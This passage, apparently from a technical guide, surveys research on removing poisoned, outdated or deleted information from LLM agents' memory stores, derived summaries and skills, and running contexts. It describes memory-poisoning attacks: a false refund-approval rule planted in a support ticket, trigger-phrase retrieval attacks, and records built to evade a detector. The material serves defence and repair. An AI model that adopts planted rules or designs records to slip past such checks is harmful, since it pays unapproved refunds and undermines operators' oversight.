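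In an ordinary chat program, each reply has the previous exchange in its context, so deleting one message would mean deleting every reply after it. DeLLM reduces the number of replies to delete by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new question. It loses some accuracy when the search doesn't return the message containing the answer. On questions about conversations of roughly 60 messages, GPT-4.1-nano got 79% right with DeLLM and 84% with the full conversation, while GPT-5-nano got 69% with DeLLM and 76% with the full conversation. With a longer history of 440 facts about invented authors, DeLLM did better than the full conversation, by 89% to 68% on GPT-4.1-nano and 84% to 82% on GPT-5-nano. Ohrimenko says this is probably because the model had less irrelevant text to read.

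Ohrimenko tested deletion with 100 invented people, each with ten personal facts. The user told the model all ten, asked it to remove one, then asked about the removed fact and three others. With the full conversation in context, GPT-4.1-nano still answered 96% of the questions about removed facts, and GPT-5-nano answered 98.5%. With DeLLM, both answered 2.5%, close to the 1% and 1.7% they got by guessing with no memory. Both still answered all the questions about the other facts.

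In a test on 20 of the invented people, Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message whose similarity to the removed fact was above a set threshold. At one threshold, the model still answered 9% of questions about removed facts, and its accuracy on questions about other facts fell from 100% to 86%. Lowering the threshold enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate cut accuracy on the other facts to 25.8%. The best threshold also varied between datasets, so an operator couldn't rely on a single setting.

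DeLLM's perfect score on the other facts doesn't measure how much of the model's useful work the deletion removed. Those facts were in the user's own messages, and DeLLM treats only the model's replies as dependent on something else. The loss of useful work could be much larger in a support agent's store, where the agent wrote most of the records. DeLLM also records no link between two statements by the user, so deleting "I live in Paris" would leave "I usually run next to the Seine" in place.

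### Asking the agent to forget

Users usually ask for a deletion in ordinary conversation. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang et al., 2026) introduces BEMULA, a benchmark that tests whether memory systems act on such requests. It has 50 synthetic conversations with 135 requests to delete anything from a single fact to all financial information or everything from June 2024. Each conversation has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could state that fact in the control version, because otherwise a system that never stored anything would appear to forget perfectly.

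The researchers tested six memory systems and models with the entire conversation in their context. They asked about the deleted facts directly and in five other ways, such as through role play or by asking the agent to confirm a guess. They also checked that the system still knew unrelated facts and could learn new ones. No system passed all the checks for more than 1.5% of requests.

That figure makes the systems look worse than they are, because a system typically has to answer eleven questions correctly to pass a request about one fact. A system that got each question right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 31% of requests. The scores for each type of question are still poor. The best memory system, LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, correctly reported a deleted fact as unavailable in 40.6% of direct questions, kept 74.0% of the unrelated facts and resisted 35.7%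 of the indirect attempts. Mem0 running on GPT-5.6-Luna forgot only 8.5% of the facts.

Most of the systems had no way to carry out the request. One stored the request as an ordinary message. Another reorganised its memory only offline, after the conversation, and a third compressed each part of the conversation once and never edited the result. A-MEM could rewrite a related note but not delete one. LangMem was the only system with a dedicated deletion function that worked during the conversation. That function is off by default, so the researchers had to switch it on, and it could delete only the notes that LangMem's own search had found. An operator can avoid these obstacles by using the store's delete command directly, but still has to find the copies.

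Some systems deleted more than they were asked to. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem kept only 20.0% of the unrelated facts, and it deleted a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. Some of the missing facts were probably never stored, because LangMem with that model could state only half of the target facts even in the control version.

Corrections seemed to work much better than deletions. When the user replaced one fact with another, every system running on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But when asked indirect questions, the systems usually revealed the old value, and none kept it out of more than 30.5% of its answers. An agent that correctly gives a user's new address may therefore still have the old one in its store.

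### Lowering the weight of suspicious records

Sometimes the operator suspects that the store contains poison but can't tell which records are bad. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe a system called DREAM that gradually weakens suspicious records instead of deleting them. Each record has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the search program ranks records by

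score = w × similarity to the task

To find suspicious records, DREAM adds a little random noise to each embedding. It then measures how similar the result is to the original, and how much closer it is to the original than to the average of the whole store. It combines these measurements into a stability score and flags records whose score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. A flagged record's suspicion score s rises, and its weight shrinks:

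w ← w × exp(−λ), where λ = λ₀(1 + k·s)(1 − c)

Here c measures how much the record has contributed to successful tasks, and λ₀ and k are settings. Liu and colleagues used λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10 for an agent that works with medical records. A record with full suspicion (s = 1) and no contribution to successful tasks (c = 0) has λ = 4.4, so one round cuts its weight to about 1% of its previous value. The record stays in the store, but almost any other record now outranks it.

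In one test, an attacker planted records that a trigger phrase would retrieve. DREAM cut the attack's success rate on the medical agent from 100% to 2.14% with GPT-5.4-mini, while accuracy on normal tasks rose from 70.83% to 85.03%. Against a second attack, which planted records through ordinary requests, the attack's success rate fell from 90.71% to 1.60% and accuracy rose from 69.52% to 77.01%. DREAM was less effective against the second attack on a question-answering agent, where 12% of attempts still succeeded.

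Average accuracy can rise even when some good records lose weight. If stability scores followed a normal distribution, about 21% of records would fall below the threshold even in a store with no poison. Suspicion halves in each round that a record passes, which limits the harm from a single false alarm. But under the published rule, a record's weight can recover only if its usefulness score is above 0.5. A genuine record with no suspicion and a usefulness of zero has λ = 0.4, so it loses a third of its weight in one round and 98% after ten.

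In the researchers' plots, genuine memories stayed close to full weight, so these losses may have been small in their tests. The risk is greatest for a rule that the agent rarely needs, such as how to handle a refund for a customer who has died. Such a rule has few chances to prove useful, and losing it would hardly change average accuracy. Accuracy also depends heavily on the settings. Raising k from 15 to 25 lowered the question-answering agent's accuracy from 61.2% to 32.4%.

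DREAM uses embeddings and task results, and never checks whether a record is true. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who understood the noise test could try to design records that pass it. Lowering weights is still a reasonable precaution during an investigation, because the operator can raise them again.

### Deleting the refund record

In the refund case, deleting the false record takes a few seconds and prevents new sessions from retrieving it and copying the $500 rule. But the rule's influence remains in 14 other stored items (the summary, the refund skill and the twelve work logs), so the agent will probably keep paying refunds without approval. Deleting the record also doesn't change the paused session or the fine-tuned weights.

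The operator should therefore keep the record in quarantine until the trace is complete, since deleting it early could also delete the links to the summary and skill. Then they can erase it, along with any reworded copies, and remove the inserted sentence from the ticket so the agent can't save the rule again. If the platform saves versions, they should check what the record contained before the attack, in case the agent changed an existing record instead of creating a new one.

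The operator should also check the genuine approval rule. If the store treated the attacker's statement as an update, it may have overwritten the genuine rule or marked it invalid. Deleting the false record would then leave the agent with no approval rule, and it might keep paying small refunds without asking. The operator should restore the rule from the company's refund policy, because other records in the agent's memory may already contain the attacker's version.

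## Rebuilding summaries, skills and other derived memories

Ordinary memory systems keep most derived items in use after their source is deleted or invalidated. Zhao and colleagues tested six such systems (Mem0, Zep, MemR³, A-MEM, O-Mem and TierMem) on recorded work from two benchmarks, ToolBench (calls to online tools) and MemoryArena (tasks that span several sessions). They deleted a source, corrected it, or simulated a migration, in which a change to a tool makes stored procedures for the old version invalid. Each system then handled the change in its usual way. Afterwards, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items were still in use, and 92.4% to 99.7% of the measured actions used invalidated information.

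The second range apparently covers only actions that depended on an affected item, since doing nothing after a deletion scored 100% on that measure. Those actions were rare, so the range doesn't mean that nearly everything an agent does goes wrong after a deletion. Withdrawing every affected item, without rebuilding any, lowered the researchers' task score by 1.96 points out of 100 on ToolBench and 4.00 points on MemoryArena. Given how they calculated the score, roughly 2% and 4% of tasks needed one of the withdrawn items.

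### Four ways to treat a derived item

Once the affected items are out of use, the operator has to decide what to do with each one. Zhao and colleagues choose among four treatments, depending on how the agent made the item and how much clean material is left:

| Treatment | When it applies | Example from the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | A program made the item and would make the same one again from the same inputs | The embedding of the summary |
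| Regenerate | A model wrote the item, and enough clean material remains to write it again | The summary and the refund skill |
| Retrain | The item is a skill in a model's weights, and the operator knows which examples to leave out | The fine-tuned model |
| Remove | None of the others is possible | The twelve work logs, as training examples |

The logs are in the last row because they record what the agent did. No program can recompute them into records of approved refunds.

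The clean material for regeneration is everything outside the affected set, plus the new version of the source if there is one. The operator could give the model the company's refund policy and records of refunds from before the attack, and have it write a new skill. Asking the model to remove the $500 rule from the old skill is riskier, because the rule may have shaped other steps, such as when the agent contacts a manager.

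Deleting every memory derived from a bad source is simple but loses good information. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes a travel assistant that read a malicious file and saved a note to consult a restricted document. It also saved a genuine fact, that contractors can claim $45 a day for meals. Uyar's system withdraws all the saved items that descend from the malicious file, then reruns only the steps that wrote them, without the bad material, so the assistant can save the meal limit again.

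In scripted tests with a store of separate records, withdrawal alone stopped the attack but left the agent unable to answer any of the later questions about genuine facts. Rerunning the writing steps let it answer 75% of them correctly. Returning to a checkpoint and redoing everything since then did equally well but took 17 model calls after detection, compared with 9 for Uyar's method. Runs with no repair took 8 calls, so the repair itself added about one call with Uyar's method and nine with the checkpoint.

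That saving disappeared when the agent kept a rolling summary, a single text that it rewrites after each session. The system couldn't safely rerun the writing steps on their own, so it always fell back to the checkpoint. Each version of the summary builds on the one before it, so a bad sentence is hard to separate from later additions. An operator who expects to retract things should therefore keep the original records and their links, even if the agent normally reads only the summary.

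### Prerequisites come first

A rebuilt item returns to use only after it passes its own checks and every affected item it needs has returned to use. If a rebuilt summary fails its checks, a skill that needs it stays withdrawn too. Zhao and colleagues' program therefore rebuilds items in order, starting with those that need no other affected item. If two items need each other, neither can be rebuilt first, so both stay withdrawn.

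The prerequisites for a rebuild can differ from the links in the provenance graph. In the refund case, the agent derived both the summary and the skill directly from the false record. But if the program that writes the new skill reads the summary, the summary has to be rebuilt first.

### Choosing what to rebuild

Rebuilding takes model calls and testing, and some items aren't worth it. Zhao and colleagues give each candidate i a value w_i and a cost c_i, and set x_i to 1 if the operator should rebuild it and 0 if not. The program then looks for the selection that maximises

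Σ w_i x_i − λ Σ c_i x_i

subject to x_i ≤ x_j whenever item i needs item j. The condition prevents the program from selecting an item without its prerequisites. It also excludes items that nobody can rebuild. The setting λ controls how much cost matters. At λ = 0 cost is ignored, and at a very high λ the program rebuilds nothing.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are three candidates:

| Item | Value | Cost | Value − 0.5 × cost |
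|---|---|---|---|
| Refund summary | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Refund skill, which needs the summary | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cached answer about delivery times | 0.3 | 1 | −0.2 |

The summary isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but the skill can't return without it. Together they are worth 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so the program rebuilds both. The cached answer has a higher value than the summary, but it stays withdrawn because nothing else needs it. If λ were 0.2, the cached answer would be worth 0.1 and the program would rebuild it too. If λ were above 1.1, the skill and summary together would be worth less than zero.

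A person can compare every possible selection of three items, but n items can have as many as 2ⁿ selections, so the program turns the problem into one about a network of pipes. It draws a pipe from a starting point to each item with a positive net value, and from each item with a negative net value to an end point. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to the size of the item's net value. The program also draws a pipe of unlimited capacity from each item to each of its prerequisites. A minimum cut blocks all flow from start to end by removing pipes with the smallest possible total capacity.

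In the example, the only path runs from the start to the skill (capacity 1.5), then to the summary (unlimited) and then to the end (0.3). The smallest cut removes the last pipe, with a capacity of 0.3. The skill and the summary are still connected to the start, so they are the items to rebuild. Their combined value is the total of the positive values minus the cut, again 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. No pipe leads to the cached answer, so it is not rebuilt.

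This always finds the best selection, and standard algorithms compute minimum cuts quickly even in large networks. Jean-Claude Picard published the equivalence in 1976. Replacing λ with a fixed spending limit would make the problem much harder to solve exactly.

The quality of the selection depends on each item's value and cost, which Zhao and colleagues take as given. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, had to devise values and costs to reimplement the selection step, and based an item's value on how many other items depended on it and its cost on the length of the prompt needed to rebuild it. In a test with three affected items in a chain, the program rebuilt all three at λ = 0.3, the setting that Zhao and colleagues used. At λ = 10 it left out one summary, which saved about 12% of the tokens over the whole task. Careful selection matters little when few items are affected, and a λ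 that suits one set of values and costs may not suit another.

### How much the repair recovered

Zhao and colleagues compared their selection with an attempt to rebuild every candidate. Cost is relative to that attempt, and the candidates exclude items marked for removal:

| Benchmark and event | Candidates restored by selection | Candidates restored by trying all | Relative cost of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
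| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, migration | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, migration | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

Selecting which items to restore recovered 91% to 94% as many items as trying to restore every item, at 57% to 76% of the cost. A simpler program that favoured items with the most value per unit of cost restored fewer items and cost more in all six tests.

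But even trying everything left more than half of the candidates out of service. Deletion was the hardest case because many derived items need the deleted source as input, whereas a correction supplies a replacement. On ToolBench, selective rebuilding recovered about 18% of the task score lost to withdrawal after a deletion and about 43% after a correction. An operator who withdraws a large affected set can therefore expect to lose much of it permanently, especially when a user has asked for a deletion.

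### Keeping items that have other support

Rebuilding items that would have been the same without the bad record is a waste. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to identify them before repairing anything. Their method, dependency-guided rollback, starts from a failed session and a list of the bad memories that caused the failure:

1. Build a provenance graph of the session's memory reads, claims, plans, tool calls, answers and memory writes. Happening later doesn't count as a link.
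2. Follow the links from each bad memory, or from the step that wrote it.
3. Check each affected item for independent support, meaning at least one source outside the affected set. Keep the items that have it.
4. Delete the bad memories. Quarantine an unsupported derived memory if it contains a specific detail, such as a number or date, that appears in a bad memory but in no clean one.
5. Rerun the unsupported steps that could have influenced the final answer, including any tool calls they need, and write a new answer.

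The last step is selective replay. In one shopping case, a poisoned memory listed a store's price for a product as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended another store at $66.95. Deleting the memory left the agent without a correct price. The method then reran the price comparison and found the cheaper store, which none of the six alternative methods did.

The researchers tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. A case counted as recovered if the new answer was correct. They then gave the repaired memory store to a fresh agent and repeated the last request. If the answer was wrong this time, the failure had recurred. The main comparison was with LLM-judge repair, in which a language model reads the failed session and writes its own repair plan. Broad replay is a version of the researchers' method that reruns nearly every kind of step instead of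 a selection. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| Method | Recovered | Recurred, of those recovered | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-judge repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback with selective replay | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided rollback with broad replay | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

For an operator, the most useful figure is the share of all cases in which the repair worked and lasted. Combining the first two columns gives about 63% for selective replay, 68% for LLM-judge repair and 78% for broad replay. Selective replay is a good way to correct an urgent answer with little computation. Broad replay is worth the extra computation when the agent will keep using the store.

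Selective replay's disadvantage against LLM-judge repair may be specific to GPT-4o. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, selective replay had slightly lower recurrence (9.1% against 10.8%) and nearly equal recovery. With Qwen3.6-27B, it had both higher recovery (66.0% against 61.3%) and lower recurrence (6.1% against 19.6%). Wang, Yu and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

Most of the recurrences with GPT-4o came from outdated records, which recurred in 78.1% of recovered cases, while poisoned records never recurred. The way the researchers built the outdated cases probably explains much of this difference. In one case, a user switched from economy to business class, but the update failed, so the store held only the old preference. Deleting that preference leaves the store with neither. The agent may still find the new preference in the conversation while repairing its answer, but a fresh agent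 has only the store. When retracting an outdated fact, the operator should check that the store contains the current one.

### Why one good source may not be enough

The support test in step 3 is lenient. For example, if a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, the method keeps the whole plan as long as it cites one unaffected source, even if that source supports only the destination. Across the 150 cases, the method examined 143 derived memories, of which 141 passed the test, and it quarantined none. The claims it chose to invalidate also matched the correct answers much less closely than those chosen by LLM-judge repair, with a score of 0.57 out of 1 against 0.95.

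Switching the test off raised recovery from 85.3% to 88.0%, barely changed recurrence, and lowered the share of good memories that survived from 100% to 98.6%. So on these cases, the test protected a few good memories but led to slightly fewer correct answers.

In the refund case, the refund skill might cite both the attacker's record and the genuine policy for returning money to a customer's card. That one clean source would be enough to keep the whole skill, including the $500 rule. The quarantine step might also miss a reworded copy of the rule, since "small refunds need no approval" doesn't contain the number 500. A stricter test would split the skill into statements and require a clean source for each one. That takes more work, but it is reasonable for any item that controls payments.

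### Older methods from databases and logic

Database engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. Gupta and Mumick's *Materialized Views* describes a view as a table derived from other tables, and a materialized view as a stored copy of the result. The copy becomes outdated when the underlying tables change, and updating it is called view maintenance. In one example, a retailer stores the total sales of each item in each shop. When a new sale arrives, the database adds it to one total instead of adding up every sale again. Repairing only the affected memories relies on the same observation, that a small change in the sources usually affects only a small part of what depends on them.

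*Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) also handles rows with more than one source. Its counting algorithm records how many separate ways the database can derive each row of a view. Deleting a source lowers the count, and the algorithm removes the row when the count reaches zero. This test is stricter than the one Wang, Yu and colleagues use, because each derivation has to be complete. A row that combines a customer's name from one table with an address from another needs both the name and the address. Under this rule, the travel plan would need clean sources for both the destination and the budget.

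Counting can fail when items depend on each other in a circle, because each may keep the other's count above zero. For database views with circular dependencies, Gupta and colleagues use Delete and Rederive, which first deletes every row that might depend on the deleted source, then restores those that the database can still derive from what remains. Withdrawing all of an agent's affected memories before rebuilding any of them follows the same order.

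Truth maintenance systems apply the idea to a program's beliefs. In Jon Doyle's 1979 system, the program stores each belief with its justifications and labels it "in" or "out". If a premise goes out, so do the beliefs that have no other valid justification. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, adapt this to agent memory with four labels: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. When a hotel sells out, for instance, the record that it has rooms becomes superseded, a claim based on that record needs verification, and the decision to book becomes historical only. The agent can then avoid the old booking plan but still explain why it made it.

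There is little evidence so far that this helps. On 300 questions, PACMI gave 3 wrong answers with labels that spread along the links between memories and 11 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The benchmark also supplied those links, which a real agent would have to record for itself.

Database methods transfer only partly to agents because, as *MemShift* (2026) points out, they depend on deterministic rebuilding. A database always computes the same total from the same sales, so a rebuilt view is exactly what it would have been without the deleted sale. A language model may word a new summary differently, omit a useful detail or add a mistake. An agent also can't subtract one ticket from a paragraph the way a database subtracts one sale from a total. Regenerated items therefore need checking, even when all their sources are clean.

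### Repairing on demand, or reading the source again

An operator can leave an affected item alone until the agent needs it, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. They studied agents that publish software and remember which components have passed a security check. Suppose a library passes because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. If someone later revokes the key, the announcement mentions only the key. The agent's record that the library passed was true when written, but the agent can no longer rely on it.

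With an ordinary store of facts, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way. The researchers' system, Tether, saves each result with the exact versions it depended on. When the agent looks up a result, Tether follows these links through the whole store and marks the result as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed. The agent then checks again before publishing. With Tether, the agent published only 0.3% of the unsafe items and made 37% fewer checks than it would have by checking everything. Marking every result as unsettled after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

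Those figures come from conversations in which users stated the dependencies alongside the results. When the dependencies and results came up in different sessions, Tether missed some links, and the agent published 9.4% to 22.1% of the unsafe items. Checking on demand also works better for security results than for summaries, because a tool can recheck whether a library passes, but checking a summary requires its sources.

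The alternative is to store no derived memory and read the sources every time. Chu compared this with memory repair on hospital records, using two models of about 7 billion parameters. The agent had to list a patient's medicines after the hospital withdrew or replaced a document. Repairing only the affected memories took a tenth to a fifth as many tokens as rebuilding the whole store. But on short records, creating, repairing and using the memories took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens in total as rereading the records.

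When records were about 10,000 tokens long, it took 2 to 14 uses for memory to become cheaper than reading everything. Part of that saving arose because the models ran out of space while extracting facts, so some content never reached memory. Reading only the documents relevant to the task was the cheapest method at every length.

Reading the sources may also help the agent pick up a correction. When the hospital record gave a new strength for one medicine, agents that reread the documents listed the new strength for all 13 patients. Agents with rebuilt or repaired memories listed it for 8 or 9, although the new value was in the text the models read every time. However, the agents that reread the documents left out other medicines more often. Chu's later tests had more patients but were still too small to confirm the difference.

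A refund policy is short, so the operator in the refund case could have the agent read the current version before each refund. The new skill would then contain the steps for sending the money and a link to the policy, with no copy of the approval rule to correct later.

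## Cleaning the context of a running agent

Repairing the memory store does nothing for a session that is already running. In the refund case, the paused session still contains the altered ticket from step 90 and the 30 steps of work that the agent did after reading it. The operator has six options, listed roughly from the least thorough to the most:

1. Tell the agent to ignore the false rule.
2. Delete the inserted statement from the transcript.
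3. Cut the statement's entries out of the KV cache.
4. Delete the statement and everything the agent derived from it.
5. Close the session and start again from nothing.
6. Return to the end of step 89 and redo the later steps without the statement.

Starting again removes the false rule but also throws away 89 steps of good work. Replay, which redoes the later steps, removes the rule without losing that work.

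### Telling the agent to ignore the item

Telling an agent to ignore a bad item is easy, but the item stays in the text that the model reads at every later step. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models on sequences in which the same items received new values up to 100 times, then asked for the latest value. Telling the models to forget the earlier values changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. When the models answered wrongly, they tended to give the value that came just before the instruction.

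Asking a model to forget facts can make it more likely to recall them. Ohrimenko gave GPT-5-nano a long list of facts about invented authors and asked it to remove 40 of them. The model answered 89% of questions about those facts correctly before the request and 95% after it. She suggests that the request may have caused the increase, because it repeated each fact closer to the question. Similarly, an operator who writes "ignore the claim that refunds under $500 need no approval" puts the false rule into the context a second time.

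*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 2,000 conversations. Advanced models struggled when a conversation contained something they had to disregard, but did well otherwise. Models that were better at remembering were not correspondingly better at forgetting.

### How errors persist in a context

An agent can also keep an error in its context by itself. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. The agent's program kept a list of goals and replaced its log of actions with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, another copy of the model reviewed the same context and tried to point out mistakes.

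Even so, the agent spent many hours looking for an item called TEA, which exists only in later remakes of the game. According to the report, fixations like this came partly from the agent's goals and partly from the reviewing copy. In the worst cases, termed "context poisoning" in the report, misinformation had spread to several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and often took a very long time to undo.

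The Pokémon agent is a single case, but Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in a controlled test in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split the instructions for tasks such as writing a program or a database query into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The models often guessed at the missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once.

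The researchers also tried restating every piece at the end of the conversation. On four of the tasks, the average scores out of 100 were:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All the pieces in one fresh prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The restatement recovered only about half of the loss, even though the last message the model received contained everything in the fresh prompt. The remaining gap of 18 points for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4o therefore comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts.

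*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) also traces most failures in such conversations to the model's previous responses. The models followed their earlier reasoning just as closely when it was misleading as when it was sound. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents become more prone to copying their earlier responses as the context grows.

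Results are mixed on whether models that reason before answering avoid the problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) had models keep a running sum and replaced their earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more new mistakes a model made at turn 100, even if it had more than 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, however, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others.

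The tasks may explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. So thinking kept the models from making new errors, but the test didn't require them to notice an old one. A planted approval rule looks like any other company rule, and an agent that reasons carefully from it will still pay the refund. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may recover more often, though recent models still struggled in the *STALE* tests.

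### Deleting text and cutting the cache

Deleting the source text works if the operator acts before the agent has written anything based on it. Yao and colleagues found no leakage in that case. Once the agent had produced an answer, a plan and a summary from the text, deleting only the source left leakage rates of 0.33 to 0.97.

Deleting text from the transcript also means that the model has to process everything after it again. An operator who runs the serving software might hope to avoid this by cutting the item's entries out of the KV cache and keeping the rest. This fails because the model computed the later entries while attending to the deleted ones. At each layer, it updates its representation h_i of token i with information from the tokens up to that point. Leaving out some details,

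h′_i = h_i + Σ_{j≤i} a_ij v_j

where v_j is the value vector for token j, and a_ij is the weight that token i gives to it. The next layer then computes the key and value for token i from h′_i.

Suppose token j is part of the false rule and token i is part of a harmless sentence five steps later. Cutting j out of the cache deletes v_j, but the software has already added a_ij v_j to h′_i and used the result to compute token i's entries in every higher layer. Those entries stay in the cache. Subtracting j's contribution from them isn't practical, because each layer's transformations mix the contributions of many tokens.

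Cutting only the item's span left leakage rates of 0.13, 0.63 and 0.93 on three sets of agent tasks, with 30 episodes on each. The agent's later actions also differed more from those of the clean reference than when nothing was removed. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the model misreading the gap in the middle of the context.

Traces in the cache probably caused only part of that leakage, because the agent's summaries and plans were also still in the context. Leakage fell to zero when the researchers removed those too, even though they apparently kept the cached entries for the remaining text. The traces in those entries were therefore too weak to reveal the item in these tests, but they might still affect decisions, so recomputing the cache is safer.

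Operators who use a commercial model service rarely face this choice, because such services reuse a cache only for text that is identical from the first token onwards. If the operator edits the transcript at step 90, the service automatically recomputes everything after the edit.

Deleting the bad item and everything derived from it stops the item from influencing the agent, but also removes any summary or plan that drew on it. An agent that never saw the item would still have written a summary and a plan, and an agent with neither may repeat work or skip a step. As with a memory store, the operator has to rebuild what the agent still needs.

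### Starting again from nothing

Starting an empty session removes the bad item from the agent's context, provided that the agent doesn't retrieve it again from memory. It also removes good information, so how much work a restart adds depends on how hard that information is to recover. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) measured this added work in a guessing game where a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. Sometimes the model misinterprets an answer, rules out the right target and makes a wrong guess. Restarting at that point took an average of 41.8 further interactions, because the model lost everything it had learned and could make the same mistake again.

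Their alternative, Loci, estimates which of the model's earlier interpretations is wrong and removes only that one. For example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m.", the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", and the user rejects the flight that it proposes. Loci considers every other flight and checks which recorded requirements it violates. If exactly one requirement is wrong, and all flights are equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is requirement i is

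N_i / N

where N_i is the number of flights that violate only requirement i, and N is the total of these numbers over all requirements. If six flights violate only the departure time and two violate only the price limit, the departure time is the wrong one with a probability of 75%.

The full method also allows for several errors at once. It gives each flight x a probability b(x), which is lower if more of the recorded requirements would have to be wrong for x to be the right one. The score of a requirement is the total probability of the flights it excludes:

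c_i = Σ b(x), summed over every flight x that requirement i excludes

If the highest score is low, Loci keeps all the requirements. If it is moderate, Loci asks the user to confirm the requirement with that score, and if it is high, Loci removes that requirement without asking.

In the guessing game, Loci took an average of 8.1 further interactions, compared with 20.2 for the best of the simpler methods, which checked the latest interpretations first. Asking the model to find its own errors also worked poorly. When both approaches checked every suspected error with the user, Loci needed 41% fewer interactions than the model's own ranking. The same model had made the errors, so whatever caused them may also have affected its diagnosis.

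Starting again came much closer to matching Loci when the user could easily restate the requirements. In conversations about hotels and similar bookings, starting again took an average of 3.17 interactions and Loci took 2.63. An operator should therefore consider how much of the session somebody could restore with a few questions.

Loci needs a list of everything the user might want. It also works on a list of separate requirements, so the program can remove one without changing the others. An agent that has mixed the bad item into a plan or a summary has no such list. The Loci experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters.

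A new session can start with one message containing all the checked information. Tests by Laban and colleagues suggest that this is a good starting point, since models given all the pieces in a fresh prompt scored about 95% as well as with the original instruction. The operator should write the message from the part of the session before the bad item entered, because a summary the agent wrote later may repeat the item.

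### How many steps an exact removal takes

Replay gives the operator the session as it would have been without the bad item. Yao and colleagues proved how many steps this takes. The session has T steps, and the bad item z entered at step τ. As before, R_t is the agent's real state after step t, R_t^{−z} is the state of a twin that never received z, and the function F computes each state from the previous one and the new observation.

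The steps before τ are clean. The agent and its twin start in the same state. If their states are the same after step t − 1, and both receive the same observation at step t, F gives them the same state after step t. Their observations differ for the first time at step τ, so

R_t = R_t^{−z} for every t < τ

The real session has therefore already computed this part of the twin's history, and the operator can reuse it for free.

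The bad item could have influenced any step from τ onwards, because each step reads the whole state left by the previous one. Some of these steps were probably unaffected, but proving this would require tracing how each token influenced every later one.

If the item did have an influence, the twin's states from τ to T may not be stored anywhere, so the operator has to compute them. The last stored state that the twin shares is R_{τ−1}, and each use of F advances the session by one step. Getting from step τ − 1 to step T therefore takes

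T − (τ − 1) = T − τ + 1 steps

Replay takes exactly this many, so no exact method can do better in the worst case.

In the refund case, the bad item entered at step 90 of 120, so the operator has to replay 120 − 90 + 1 = 31 steps instead of all 120. If it had entered at step 10, the operator would have to replay 111 steps, saving only 9. The length of the replay depends on how much work the agent did between reading the item and being paused, so noticing the problem early leaves fewer steps to replay.

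### Selective replay

The system that Yao and colleagues built, selective replay, works as follows:

1. Use the provenance graph to find the source of the bad item and the step at which it first entered the context.
2. Go back to the latest checkpoint before that step. Keep the KV cache up to that point, drop the rest, and restore the tools' data from a snapshot.
3. Give the agent the later observations again, in order and without the bad item.
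4. Have the agent write new replies, plans and summaries wherever the old ones could depend on the item.

During the replay, the system reruns tools that only read data or reuses their recorded results. It simulates actions that would affect the outside world, so the agent doesn't, for example, pay the same refund twice. The checkpoints take up little space, at most 4.4 kilobytes in the tests, because each one records a position in the cache instead of copying the cache. If the only checkpoint is at the start of the session, the result is still correct, but the model has to process about 1,000 more tokens, which took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds in the tests.

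The result exactly equals the twin's state only under three assumptions. One is that the model's choices are deterministic, or that the operator can reproduce the random numbers behind them. When the researchers met this condition, selective replay matched a full rerun token for token in all 450 comparisons. Hosted models often vary even at the setting that should remove randomness, where Laban and colleagues still found gaps of around 30 points between good and bad runs of the same multi-turn task. When the model varies, replay produces one of the sessions the twin could have had, which is enough for most purposes.

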